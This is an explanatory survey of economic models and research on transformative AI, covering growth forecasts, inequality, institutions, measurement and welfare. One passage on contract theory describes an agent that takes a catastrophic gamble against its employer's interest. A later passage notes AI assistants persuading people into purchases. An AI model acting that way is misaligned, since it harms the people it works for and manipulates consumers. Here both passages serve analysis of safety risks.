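The planner in Epoch AI's model would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation even a few years sooner would be extremely valuable. In a more cautious version of the model, the planner undervalues research and sees a 50 percent chance that automation will stall at 30 percent of tasks. It still invests 15 percent of output, far more than was actually spent.

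With its default settings, GATE also predicted growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI itself considered extremely unlikely. The prediction is high partly because GATE assumes software can eventually do every task without robots. GATE also assumes that technology unrelated to AI never improves, which lowers predicted growth. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that the quantitative predictions are unreliable and that the solver can make errors for some settings. GATE is therefore weak evidence about dates, but better evidence that a society that knew full automation was achievable would invest far more than the world does now.

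### Generations and countries

Neither model distinguishes young people from old, or one country from another. Seth Benzell and several co-authors have built a model that does both, using two standard methods. An overlapping-generations model follows people of different ages, who typically save while they work and spend their savings in retirement. A computable general equilibrium model uses a computer to find the prices at which supply equals demand in every market, and its parameters are set to match real economies.

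Age matters because wages pay for much of the next generation's capital. Suppose output is 100 and young workers earn 60. They save a third of their wages, and that 20 becomes the next generation's entire capital stock. If AI raises output by 10 percent but cuts labour's share from 60 to 45 percent, wages fall to 49.5 and savings to 16.5, so the next generation starts with 17.5 percent less capital. Ghosts of Electricity describes a paper on this mechanism, "Robots Are Us", by Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff and others. In its model, automation can eventually make the economy shrink. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, criticises task-based models for ignoring this harm to later generations. The danger is smaller if owners of capital save much of their income, as rich people tend to do.

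*Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* (Benzell, Ye and colleagues, 2021) models 17 regions and three skill groups. In the model, automation has a moderate effect on output and little effect on interest rates, but greatly increases inequality. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) uses the same model to study automation ten times as fast. In that scenario, capital's share of American income rises from about 34 percent to 60 percent by 2060.

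Firms in the model adopt the new technology only where it costs less than the labor it replaces. Suppose a machine costs $100,000, wears out at 10 percent a year and replaces one worker. The machine costs $13,000 a year at an interest rate of 3 percent and $18,000 at 8 percent. A firm whose workers each cost $50,000 a year would buy it at either rate, but one whose workers each cost $15,000 would buy it only at 3 percent.

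In this model, AI in rich countries can hold back poorer ones. American firms adopt AI immediately, and their demand for capital raises interest rates around the world. People who expect to be richer also save less. Capital therefore accumulates more slowly until the middle of the century, and China doesn't adopt the frontier technology until 2046. By 2050, American GDP is more than 70 percent above its baseline, while world GDP is almost unchanged.

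Within the United States, everyone gains in the main scenario, but the gains are very unequal. Between 2022 and 2060, annual labour income rises by $10,000 for the lowest-earning 76 percent and by $350,000 for the top 4 percent. If AI also favours the most skilled workers, the GDP gain halves and every low-skilled person born before 2060 is worse off than they would be without AI.

The model also includes government budgets. Paying every American $5,000 a year, funded by a value-added tax or a progressive income tax, would make the lowest-earning 76 percent better off but lower GDP by 2 to 3 percent by 2050. If the United States alone raised corporate taxes to fund the payments, businesses would leave and all groups would be worse off.

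The latest version, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Transition*, gives more weight to population. In its baseline, the United States produces 14.4 percent of world output in 2100, a share that would fall to 9.2 percent if the country ended immigration. With transformative AI, the American share would be 25.3 percent, compared with 16.9 percent for China. These figures assume that the United States keeps a technological lead all century, so they are not evidence that it will.

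### Why the models disagree

| | Anthropic's scenarios | GATE | Benzell and Ye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | United States to 2030 | World, over several decades | 17 regions to 2100 |
| Speed of AI progress | Assumed | Depends on investment | Assumed |
| Work AI can do | Cognitive work | Eventually everything | Set through capital's share of income |
| Source of capital | Investors, at a fixed elasticity | A planner who can cut consumption | Households and foreign investors |
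| Displaced workers | Search for new jobs | Move at once or never work again | Wages adjust for each skill group |

The Anthropic model and GATE have similar elasticities of substitution (0.5 and about 0.6), so bottlenecks explain little of the difference between them. Their growth rates are also fairly close at similar stages of automation. In the Anthropic model's extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of human work by 2030 and growth is 15 percent. In the Epoch AI simulation described earlier, which used GATE's default settings, growth can pass 20 percent at about that point. With both investment brakes on and displaced workers unable to move, growth in GATE is 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. The models differ more in what happens afterwards, because AI in GATE goes on to take over physical work.

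The supply of capital matters more for the comparison with Benzell and Ye. The extreme scenario needs about $19 trillion of extra investment a year in the United States alone, while the whole world saves roughly $30 trillion a year, based on figures in the *GATE* paper. GATE's planner can raise the money by making people consume less. Households in Benzell and Ye's model consume more because they expect to be rich later, which delays growth by decades outside the countries that adopt first.

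The Anthropic model leaves out expectations of this kind. Under the interest-rate equation from the previous section, if everyone expected and shared in growth of 15 percent a year, the real interest rate would be about 16 percent (with impatience of 1 percent and an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1). The return to capital in the model's extreme scenario is 8.3 percent. Korinek and colleagues plan to add the link between growth and returns, and expect it could raise the return substantially. Under their wage equation, a higher return would leave workers less of the gain.

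## Institutions and research programmes

An AI company published one of the three models just compared, a nonprofit published another, and university economists built the third. This mix of institutions is recent. For decades, only a few economists wrote about machines that could do all human work, and they mostly worked alone.

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, though he did not expect mass unemployment. In 2001 Robin Hanson built a growth model in which machines first raise wages and later replace workers, while output grows many times faster than before. In a 2015 paper, William Nordhaus searched economic data for signs of an approaching "singularity" and found none in most of his tests.

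### From narrow AI to transformative AI

The NBER held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017. Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb edited the resulting volume, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda* (2019), which dealt mostly with narrow systems that were good at one task. Exceptions included the chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones on growth when AI automates research. In the final chapter, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that the brain is a computer made of meat and that computers would eventually do nearly everything people can. Agrawal and colleagues report that Agrawal opened the 2025 conference by reading parts of Kahneman's talk aloud.

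That conference took place at Stanford on 18 and 19 September 2025. Brynjolfsson asked the authors to "suspend disbelief" and take transformative AI as given. This let tax economists and labour economists study the same future without first agreeing on when it would arrive. Because the sixteen papers in the volume start from that assumption, they are not evidence that economists expect transformative AI. NBER rules also barred the authors from recommending policies, so the volume analyses taxes and safety spending without endorsing any measure.

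The organisers' research agenda names nine "grand challenges". The table matches them roughly with the papers in the volume.

| Grand challenge | Closest papers in the volume |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | Restrepo on work and growth; Coyle and Poquiz on measuring output |
| Innovation | Benjamin Jones on research; Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb on geniuses; Mullainathan and Rambachan on algorithms in science |
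| Income distribution | Restrepo on wages; Korinek and Lockwood on taxes |
| Decision-making power | Brynjolfsson and Hitzig on central control |
| Geoeconomics | Athey and Scott Morton on countries that import AI |
| Information flows | Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet on news |
| Safety risks | Charles Jones on spending to prevent extinction |
| Human well-being | Stevenson on meaning without work; Ludwig and colleagues on algorithms that help people choose |
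| Transition dynamics | Manning and Aguirre on displaced workers |

The other three papers, on AI agents and the organisation of firms, don't fit neatly under any heading. Five of the nine challenges have only one paper each. The geoeconomics paper is about a country that buys AI, so the volume contains almost nothing about rivalry between the countries that build it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues republished the agenda in 2026 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists.

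### Who does the research and who pays

Much of the research now happens outside universities. The Economist's *Meet the world’s top AI-pilled economists* (2026) profiles economists who take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously and notes that most of them are not in "ivory towers".

| Programme | What it mainly produces | Source of money |
|---|---|---|
| NBER initiative on digital economics and AI | Conferences and volumes | Sloan Foundation and Microsoft |
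| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Research agenda, employment data | University and outside support |
| University of Virginia initiative | Scenarios and policy research | University and outside support |
| Epoch AI | Data on AI trends, the GATE model | Grants, donations and commissioned work |
| METR | Tests of AI systems, studies of AI research | Donations |
| Forethought | Theory of rapid AI progress and its risks | Donations |
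| Windfall Trust | Research briefs, policy workshops | Donations |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Data on AI use, scenarios, policy papers | The companies themselves |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Economics of Transformative AI* describes a programme that develops theories, tools and benchmarks. The programme's best-known product is a dashboard built with the payroll company ADP. The dashboard follows 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations almost in real time (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'We are driving in the fog'*). The Virginia initiative grew out of Korinek's work on scenarios. Korinek is now on leave from the university and heads Transformative AI Economic Studies at Anthropic (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*).

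The Windfall Trust works closer to policy. At a workshop in Washington, it asked more than 40 economists, technologists and policy experts to imagine that by 2030 growth had nearly doubled but underemployment had risen from 8 to 14 percent. The participants expected more unrest and fewer births, and thought retraining would not be enough. The Trust's *Brief #13* also describes a new public body, the UK's AI Economics Institute, under the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson. More than thirty firms, including BT and Rolls-Royce, have agreed to give the institute data on AI in their workplaces.

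AI companies have hired economists quickly. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku 2026) reports that Anthropic hired Korinek and Charles Jones, and Google hired Imas, between May and July 2026. All three are on leave from their universities, as is OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, who co-wrote one of the sixteen NBER papers. Anthropic's *Economics* describes a team that publishes an index of how people use AI and funds outside research. The company has pledged $350 million for research and retraining, which is small relative to its revenue but very large for such a small field.

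### The statement of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham of METR published an 88-word statement called "We Must Act Now". They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more, and much faster, than the Industrial Revolution did, bringing both job losses and higher living standards. They therefore called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the subject and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" needed to steer AI towards complementing people.

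More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, initially signed the statement, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later, nearly 2,000 had signed. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists signatories from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, and attributes this range to a text that was "tight and vague". The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. The most surprising signatories were Acemoglu and Johnson, who had long played down fears about AI and jobs. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see* notes that Acemoglu still doubts AI will move as fast as its boosters claim, and that the statement contains no concrete policies.

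The vagueness put some people off. In *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, the economics blogger Smith (2026) refused to sign because the organisers might later propose specific policies, and the public would assume that every signatory supported them. Smith also quotes Acemoglu as saying that he helped to revise the text and could not have signed the first version.

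Smith mainly objects to the idea of steering innovation. Inventors do not know whether a technology will replace workers or help them, and the more general the technology, the less they know. James Watt could not have listed the uses of steam power. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, wrongly predicted the end of human radiologists. Smith thinks a panel of experts that tried to encourage the right inventions would hand out rewards and punishments almost at random.

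This is a strong objection to choosing between lines of research. In the surveyor example, the same software automated a task and augmented a job, so it would be hard to classify even with hindsight. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, wants to test whether the company can direct its technology towards augmenting workers, but told an audience at Harvard that he did not know if it was possible, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). The objection is much weaker against changes in general incentives, because a government that taxes labour more heavily than equipment can reduce the difference without predicting what anyone will invent.

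John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing. Andrew McAfee, who has worked with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, makes a milder version of the same complaint in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026). He agrees that AI will transform the economy but dislikes building guardrails against harms that may never arrive. He rewrote the statement to ask instead for the ability to respond quickly.

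Korinek replies that steam and electricity gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI may allow only a few years. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. If a government needs three years to set up wage insurance and AI displaces most of the affected workers within two, the insurance will come too late for them even if the government starts immediately. If the displacement takes fifteen years, the government has time to see which workers need help. Some preparations make sense either way, such as collecting better data or passing a benefit whose cost stays low unless wages fall.

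### Whether to trust research by AI companies

AI companies have data that nobody else has. Lichtenberg describes how Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo compared five measures of how exposed jobs are to AI. The two based on conversations with Claude and with Microsoft's Copilot give systematically lower exposure than the three that do not measure use. The five disagree most about the jobs that seem most at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation. A researcher who relies on company data may therefore reach a less alarming conclusion, even if everyone involved is honest.

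Economists might also worry about what companies choose to publish. Suppose a company's economists complete ten sound studies, of which five find that AI helps workers and five find that it hurts them. If the company publishes all five favourable studies and two of the unfavourable ones, 71 percent of its published studies are favourable, even though each is correct. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He would not name the firms, so outsiders cannot check the claim, but employees of social media companies have previously alleged that their employers kept research on harm to users private.

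A subtler problem is the choice of questions. *هل يسقط الاقتصاديون في فخ «المال والبيانات»؟* (Keynes 2026), a Financial Times column in Arabic translation, cites a study that found European research using data from digital platforms focused disproportionately on consumers rather than on subjects such as workers' rights. People who hope to work for AI companies might also censor themselves. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of working at Anthropic one day.

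The companies' defenders have reasonable replies. Keynes reports that Anthropic's economists published in advance their method for measuring labour-market disruption, which makes it harder to hide a bad result. Academics on leave have reputations to protect, and one researcher thought that OpenAI's grants were too small to tempt a leading economist to change a finding. AI companies also seem more willing to share data than earlier technology companies were. But publishing a method in advance protects only the studies that use it, and does not address questions that nobody at the company studies.

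Readers cannot judge a company's independence by whether its results are gloomy. The high unemployment in Anthropic's extreme scenario is bad publicity in one sense, but it might also persuade investors that the product is powerful. Whether outsiders can rerun the calculation is a more useful test. They can do this with the scenario model, but less easily with statistics drawn from private conversations.

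Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time, pushed the company to share more data on how people use ChatGPT. But she told Tiku that such data cannot show whether an agent is about to replace an outsourced worker. Answering that question requires records from employers, so the British institute's agreements with firms may be more valuable than another release of chat statistics.

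### Whether economists should build this field

In *Economists, mobilize*, Joel Becker of METR argues that far too few economists work on transformative AI. Becker starts from Cunningham's view that AI has more than a 10 percent chance of surpassing people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years, and that economists should treat this possibility as urgently as a world war or Covid. According to Becker, groups such as METR lack the staff to answer even some basic questions, so a newcomer could contribute quickly.

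Becker thinks the most important research questions are when AI will sharply accelerate AI research, how soon superintelligence might follow and what governments should do about it. He considers studies of how last year's chatbots affected a particular group of workers much less important. He would rather see randomised trials of AI in technical work, repeated surveys of the same workers, and contests in which people and AI tackle open-ended problems under equal conditions.

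Some people in the AI safety community doubt that recruiting economists would help. They think economics inclines people to assume that the future will look fairly normal, and that economists have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. They would prefer projects in which economists work alongside computer scientists, forecasters and historians. The record gives them some support, since three of the four numbers in Acemoglu's 2024 estimate were out of date within two years. AI changes every few months, so economists who wait for clean data will usually be describing an old version of it.

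A comment on the forum LessWrong, *probably less than a dozen economists*, makes a more sweeping objection. The commenter argues that economics is about scarcity and so offers little insight into transformative AI. On this view, nothing is scarce if AI kills everyone, cognitive labour is no longer scarce if it goes well, and life goes on much as before if it never arrives. But chips, energy and land would still be scarce, and owned by someone, even if cognitive labour were abundant. Economics also bears on which of these futures people get, since that depends partly on choices such as how much a society spends on safety.

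Contract theory is a good test of whether economics can contribute to safety itself. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for economists entering the field, highlights a 2015 result by Gabriel Carroll. Suppose an employer does not know everything an agent could do and pays it half of whatever it produces. One action the employer knows about produces 100 and costs the agent 20, so the agent would gain 50 − 20 = 30. The agent will choose another action only if it gains at least 30 from it. Its half of the output must then be at least 30, and the employer receives the other half, so the employer also gets at least 30 whatever the agent does.

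The guarantee fails if some action can do severe harm. Suppose the agent can take a costless gamble with a 99 percent chance of producing 200 and a 1 percent chance of destroying 100,000, which it could never repay. The agent expects to gain 99 and takes the gamble, while the employer expects to lose 901. Finding a contract that limits such harm and still leaves the agent useful is an open problem. The guide suggests that economists may have neglected such extreme outcomes because they prefer to study trade-offs, which makes work on catastrophes hard to publish.

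Other critics think the field is already attracting too much attention. Tax Research UK's *Who will fund the economic heretics* (2026) reports Stephen Kinsella's argument that the money, prestige and jobs in AI will draw economists away from inequality, climate, health and migration without anyone having to censor them. Whether that would be a loss depends on how likely transformative AI is, a question the 2025 conference told its authors to set aside.

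*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on what more economists could contribute. It found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. If so, agreement on timelines would leave most of the disagreement unresolved. The experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

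## What the models do not yet measure or include

If experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, better tests of AI alone will not resolve much of their disagreement. Tom Cunningham of METR argues that economists have neither an agreed measure of AI capability in economic terms nor a standard model of its impact. He also complains that most academic forecasts, including Acemoglu's, effectively assume that AI will not improve.

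### From benchmark scores to savings

A growth model requires estimates of how much of the wage bill AI can affect and how much money it saves there. A benchmark measures only the share of test problems that a system solves. Suppose a person is paid $100 to do a task. AI attempts it for $5, then a person checks the attempt and, if it failed, does the task from scratch. The saving depends on the cost of checking as well as on how often AI succeeds.

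| AI's success rate | Total cost if checking costs $20 | Total cost if checking costs $60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $75 | $115 |
| 75% | $50 | $90 |
| 95% | $30 | $70 |

When the success rate rises from 50 to 75 percent, the saving on the first task doubles from $25 to $50. AI was not worth using on the second task before, but now it saves $10. Benchmark problems tend to have clear answers, so growth estimates based on benchmarks may be too high for work that is hard to check. These estimates may also be too low, because they leave out work that used to be too expensive to do.

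The usage records and surveys that Korinek and colleagues rely on show where people use AI, but not what the finished work costs. Economists would need to measure that cost, including the cost of checking and fixing the work, for a sample of tasks weighted by what employers spend on them.

### What GDP misses

*Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) describes a "paradox of efficiency", in which measured output falls even as people become better off. Suppose households pay accountants $300 for a tax return, and AI then does the same job for $5. The effect on real GDP depends on what the accountants do next and on how statisticians classify the AI service.

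| How statisticians treat the AI service | Accountants find equally productive work | Accountants find work half as productive |
|---|---|---|
| The same service at a lower price | +$295 million | +$145 million |
| A new and unrelated product | 0 | −$150 million |

The top row is correct because households have the same tax returns as before and the accountants now produce something else too. The bottom row leaves out $295 million of that gain. In the bottom right cell, recorded output falls even though people have more.

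Statisticians find it hard to measure AI services accurately because the services change quickly and their quality is difficult to observe. Free services are even harder to record. In May 2025, about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's estimated 400 million weekly users paid for its standard subscription. Household consumption in the national accounts does not explicitly include free use of the service.

Public services have a similar problem, because statisticians often value them at cost. If a benefits office spends $10 million deciding 100,000 claims, and AI lets it decide them equally well for $6 million, its recorded output may fall by 40 percent.

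These gaps mean that official figures probably understate the growth that AI causes. The figures could miss a moderate acceleration, but hardly an explosive one. For three percentage points of growth a year to go unrecorded for five years, the average American would have to be getting unrecorded benefits from AI worth more than $13,000 a year by the end, or about 16 percent of today's GDP per person. Free chatbots and quicker paperwork seem unlikely to be worth that much, though large advances in medicine could be.

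The international rules for national accounts, revised in 2025, classify AI as a separate type of software and count data as an asset. They value data at its production cost, although the same data becomes more valuable when better models can use it. Coyle and Poquiz would like statisticians to also record which AI services firms buy and how people spend their time at work. Two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, found that about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI, but such surveys rarely record how much AI firms use. Corrado's *Review of "Making AI Count"* (2025) recommends statistics by business function, such as customer service or design, because an industry's totals can look the same while the work inside its firms changes completely.

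### When displaced workers spend less

Most of the growth models described earlier assume that someone buys whatever the economy can produce. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) shows how AI could instead leave the economy short of demand. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while owners save more of each extra dollar as they get richer. Automation raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent and raises the output the economy could produce by 10 percent.

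| | Before | Central bank keeps the real interest rate fixed | Central bank keeps everyone employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47 |

In the middle column, the economy becomes more productive and also poorer. Workers spend all they earn, so owners must buy the rest of the output, either to consume or to invest. At a fixed real interest rate, the amount owners buy depends only on their income, which therefore stays at 40. Because that income must be 43 percent of output, output must be 93.

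Lower interest rates can turn the slump into a boom, but Fornaro and Wolf see two difficulties. At first, automation reduces demand for labour before new capital raises output much, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise instead. Later, weak spending by workers might push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, where central banks have little room to act. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which would hold down firms' costs and support workers' incomes.

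They don't predict a slump, and a central bank that did nothing for decades would be very unusual. Leaving out demand matters most for forecasts of the next few years, when weak demand could lower growth and raise unemployment. Heavy investment in AI adds to demand, so it could have the opposite effect for a while.

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain why firms might automate too much even if they all foresee the fall in demand. Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI does the same job for $30. Suppose also that displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay and that workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each replaced worker then reduces the industry's sales by $35. A monopoly would bear that whole loss, but one of ten equal firms would bear only $3.50 of it.

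If installing AI costs nothing for the easiest job and $140 for the hardest, a monopolist automates 25 percent of jobs, ten competing firms automate 47.5 percent, and a very large number of firms automate 50 percent. In the last case, lost sales and installation costs cancel the entire saving, so profits are the same as before automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation fixes the problem, because a universal basic income or a tax on capital income does not change each firm's incentive to automate. The production efficiency theorem normally rules out such a tax, but it is derived for an economy without this kind of spillover.

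The argument is logically sound but may not describe a whole economy. In the basic model, firms produce as much as before and the fall in demand only lowers their prices, so the model explains lost profits better than it does a recession. It also assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that firms still automate too much when owners spend some of their income there and wages can adjust. However, sales that one industry loses may still go to another.

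*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) models an economy in which mass production needs a mass market. In the model, AI eliminates skilled labour and demand for mass-produced goods falls, which hurts the owners of capital too. For example, if a phone costs $1 billion to design and each unit costs $200 to make, ten million buyers can have it for $300 each, but one million would have to pay $1,200 each.

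Investors are also discussing the idea. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) describes a speculative essay from Citrini Research in which companies replace their staff and lose their customers, and share prices fall by 38 percent. To judge how likely this is, economists need to know how much of their extra income AI's owners spend and how quickly displaced workers recover their lost income.

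### Robots and differences between workers

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, wages outside cognitive work rise by a third, partly because the model leaves out advances in robotics. Suppose a builder's pay would rise from $50,000 to $67,000, but a robot that does the same work costs $60,000 a year. Firms would start buying the robot once pay passed $60,000, so the builder's raise would stop at 20 percent. If the robot cost $40,000, the builder would end up earning less than before. Adding robots to such models would raise projected growth and lower projected wages for the workers who currently gain most in them.

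In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, the economist Marinescu thinks firms will not be able to automate physical jobs cheaply in the medium run. Drawing on 2025 work with Konrad Kording, she expects many workers to move from intellectual jobs to physical ones. GATE, by contrast, simplifies by leaving out the need for robots. Data are missing on the cost, for each task, of robots that work reliably outside demonstrations.

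Models also treat workers as more alike than they are. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) focus on the expertise that work requires instead of counting jobs. If AI takes over the simple parts of an occupation, the remaining work requires more expertise and pays more. If it takes over the expert parts, more people can do the remaining work, and pay falls. For example, a surveyor who no longer has to read property records can spend the day on difficult valuations, but if AI did the valuations, a much less qualified person could photograph the house.

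This richer treatment would change estimates of inequality more than those of GDP. It could also allow pay to fall without a fall in jobs. Korinek and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson in which technology that standardises tasks lowers wages but not employment. Testing these theories requires tracking the same people's tasks and pay for years, including after they change employer.

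### Who would agree to the transfers

The transfers that Jackson and Kanik model could leave every group of workers better off, but governments might not make them. Under a standard theorem of welfare economics, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing what people own and leaving the rest to markets. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* objects that people whom AI has made powerful could resist the redistribution.

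Trammell and Ho describe a related worry about a universal basic income. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because employers needed educated workers, who lived close together in cities and could organise strikes. Suppose output is 100, owners receive 40, workers receive 60, and nothing runs without workers. A general strike would cost the owners all 40, so they have good reason to make concessions. Now suppose output is 500 and workers add only 5, which they receive as wages. Raising their income back to 60 would take 11 percent of output, but a strike would cost the owners nothing and so give them no reason to agree.

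Workers would still have votes and would far outnumber owners, but their votes may count for less if companies can shape the rules. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's huge need for capital has increased the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture, or bending regulation in its own favour.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* raises the opposite possibility, that voters who feel shut out of a boom will block it. Growth would then be slower than the models predict. A credible threat to block data centres might also help workers by giving them the bargaining power that strikes used to provide. The threat works best before automation is complete, which is a reason to settle the terms of redistribution early.

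Models of tax policy usually solve for the tax that is best for society. To include politics, they would have to derive taxes and AI regulation from voting and lobbying. Evidence on how people vote when jobs disappear in a growing economy would be especially useful, since recessions are a poor guide.

### Poorer countries

Little research covers low-income countries, whose prospects *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* calls "particularly neglected". Countries with many workers and little capital have often caught up with richer ones by selling goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce. If AI can replace that labour, low-income countries may no longer be able to grow this way.

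Suppose a country of 50 million people has a GDP of $200 billion and exports of $40 billion. A million of its people work in call centres and software firms that serve foreign customers. They earn $8,000 a year each and bring in $12 billion of the exports. If the country loses half of this business to AI and the 500,000 displaced workers find local jobs at $3,000, their combined income falls by $2.5 billion a year, or 1.25 percent of GDP.

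Total exports fall by 15 percent, so the country has to import less, borrow abroad or export something else. Its currency would probably weaken, making foreign machinery and AI subscriptions more expensive just when firms need them. Low wages only partly protect these workers, because their foreign customers can buy the same AI as everyone else. The workers' government also cannot tax the money those customers save by switching to AI, because the savings are made in another country.

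Cheap AI could offset the $2.5 billion in lost pay if its medical, farming and teaching advice were worth $50 a year to each inhabitant. But this benefit might not count toward GDP, and it would not bring in foreign currency. Including this channel would therefore lower forecasts of poor countries' exports and investment, but it could raise or lower forecasts of their welfare.

Athey and Scott Morton's work on countries that pay monopoly prices for AI and the 17-region model by Benzell and colleagues are a start, but neither traces the loss of service exports in detail. Doing so would require data on local AI prices and trade records that show which tasks foreign customers buy.

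### Pay, purpose and what counts as welfare

Even a generous transfer replaces only a worker's income. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, Stevenson asks whether people would be happier if AI made them rich, and whether they would find meaning without work.

Stevenson finds that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. The effect of AI on life satisfaction therefore depends heavily on who receives the gains. Suppose nine people earn $50,000 each, a tenth person earns $500,000, and AI doubles their total income. If every income doubles, total life satisfaction rises more than six times as much as it would if the tenth person received the whole gain.

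| Who receives the extra income | Average gain in satisfaction (1 = the effect of doubling one's income) |
|---|---|
| Only the richest person | 0.15 |
| Everyone, in proportion to income | 1 |
| Everyone, in equal amounts | 1.4 |

The pattern holds within and between countries, but it does not guarantee that growth will make people happier. Since the early 1990s a growing share of Americans have said they are "not too happy", although the country has become richer.

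Meaning is less closely tied to income. In a Gallup survey of 132 countries, people in poorer countries were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose. Other researchers found that this difference disappears after accounting for religion. Japan's government surveys people about *ikigai*, the feeling that life is worth living, and finds that volunteering and community life matter much more for it than income.

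How much paid work contributes to well-being is disputed. A Ford School page quotes Stevenson as saying that most American workers get meaning from their connections to other people, not from work. The page also presents the link between national income and purpose as proof that work is unrelated to happiness, but a comparison of countries cannot show what happens to a person who loses a job. Marinescu cites evidence that losing a job significantly increases mortality, while other studies find that low-income workers report more purpose after they retire. Both findings can be true, since a retired person usually has a pension and a respected place in society, and someone who has just lost a job may have neither.

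Stevenson's closest historical parallel is housework. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners at first led to higher standards instead of more free time, and in 1965 American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. Many felt the work had lost its point, and new roles for women took years to develop. Knowledge workers could go through something similar if AI does in minutes what they spent decades learning to do well. Marinescu adds that no mechanism encourages people to coach a team or look after a neighbour the way wages encourage them to work.

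The value people place on work, apart from its pay, could raise or lower estimates of the compensation they would need after losing a job. Someone who loses a $40,000 job they disliked might be equally well off with $35,000 and no job, while someone who loved the job might need $45,000. Researchers could measure this by following displaced workers who receive transfers equal to their lost income and comparing them with similar people who keep their jobs.

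A more fundamental difficulty, which Ruan points out, is that AI can influence what people choose to buy. Economists usually judge what something is worth to people by what they choose to pay for it. If an assistant persuades someone to spend $50 on something they would never otherwise have wanted, this method counts the purchase as evidence of a benefit.

Ruan also expects prices to become a worse guide to value. When AI makes a medical diagnosis almost free, the price is a poor measure of what the diagnosis is worth to the patient. Ruan's alternative, "Flourishing Value Theory", judges a policy or technology by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to live well. Some dimensions of living well have minimum levels, and gains in other dimensions cannot make up for falling below them.

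Such minimums could reverse conclusions drawn from models that count only consumption. But Ruan has not yet set them or turned the theory into equations, so two people could apply the theory to the same policy and reach different conclusions. Related work by Perrier (2026), which Ruan cites, considers AI systems that might have welfare of their own, which even a perfect measure of human flourishing would omit.
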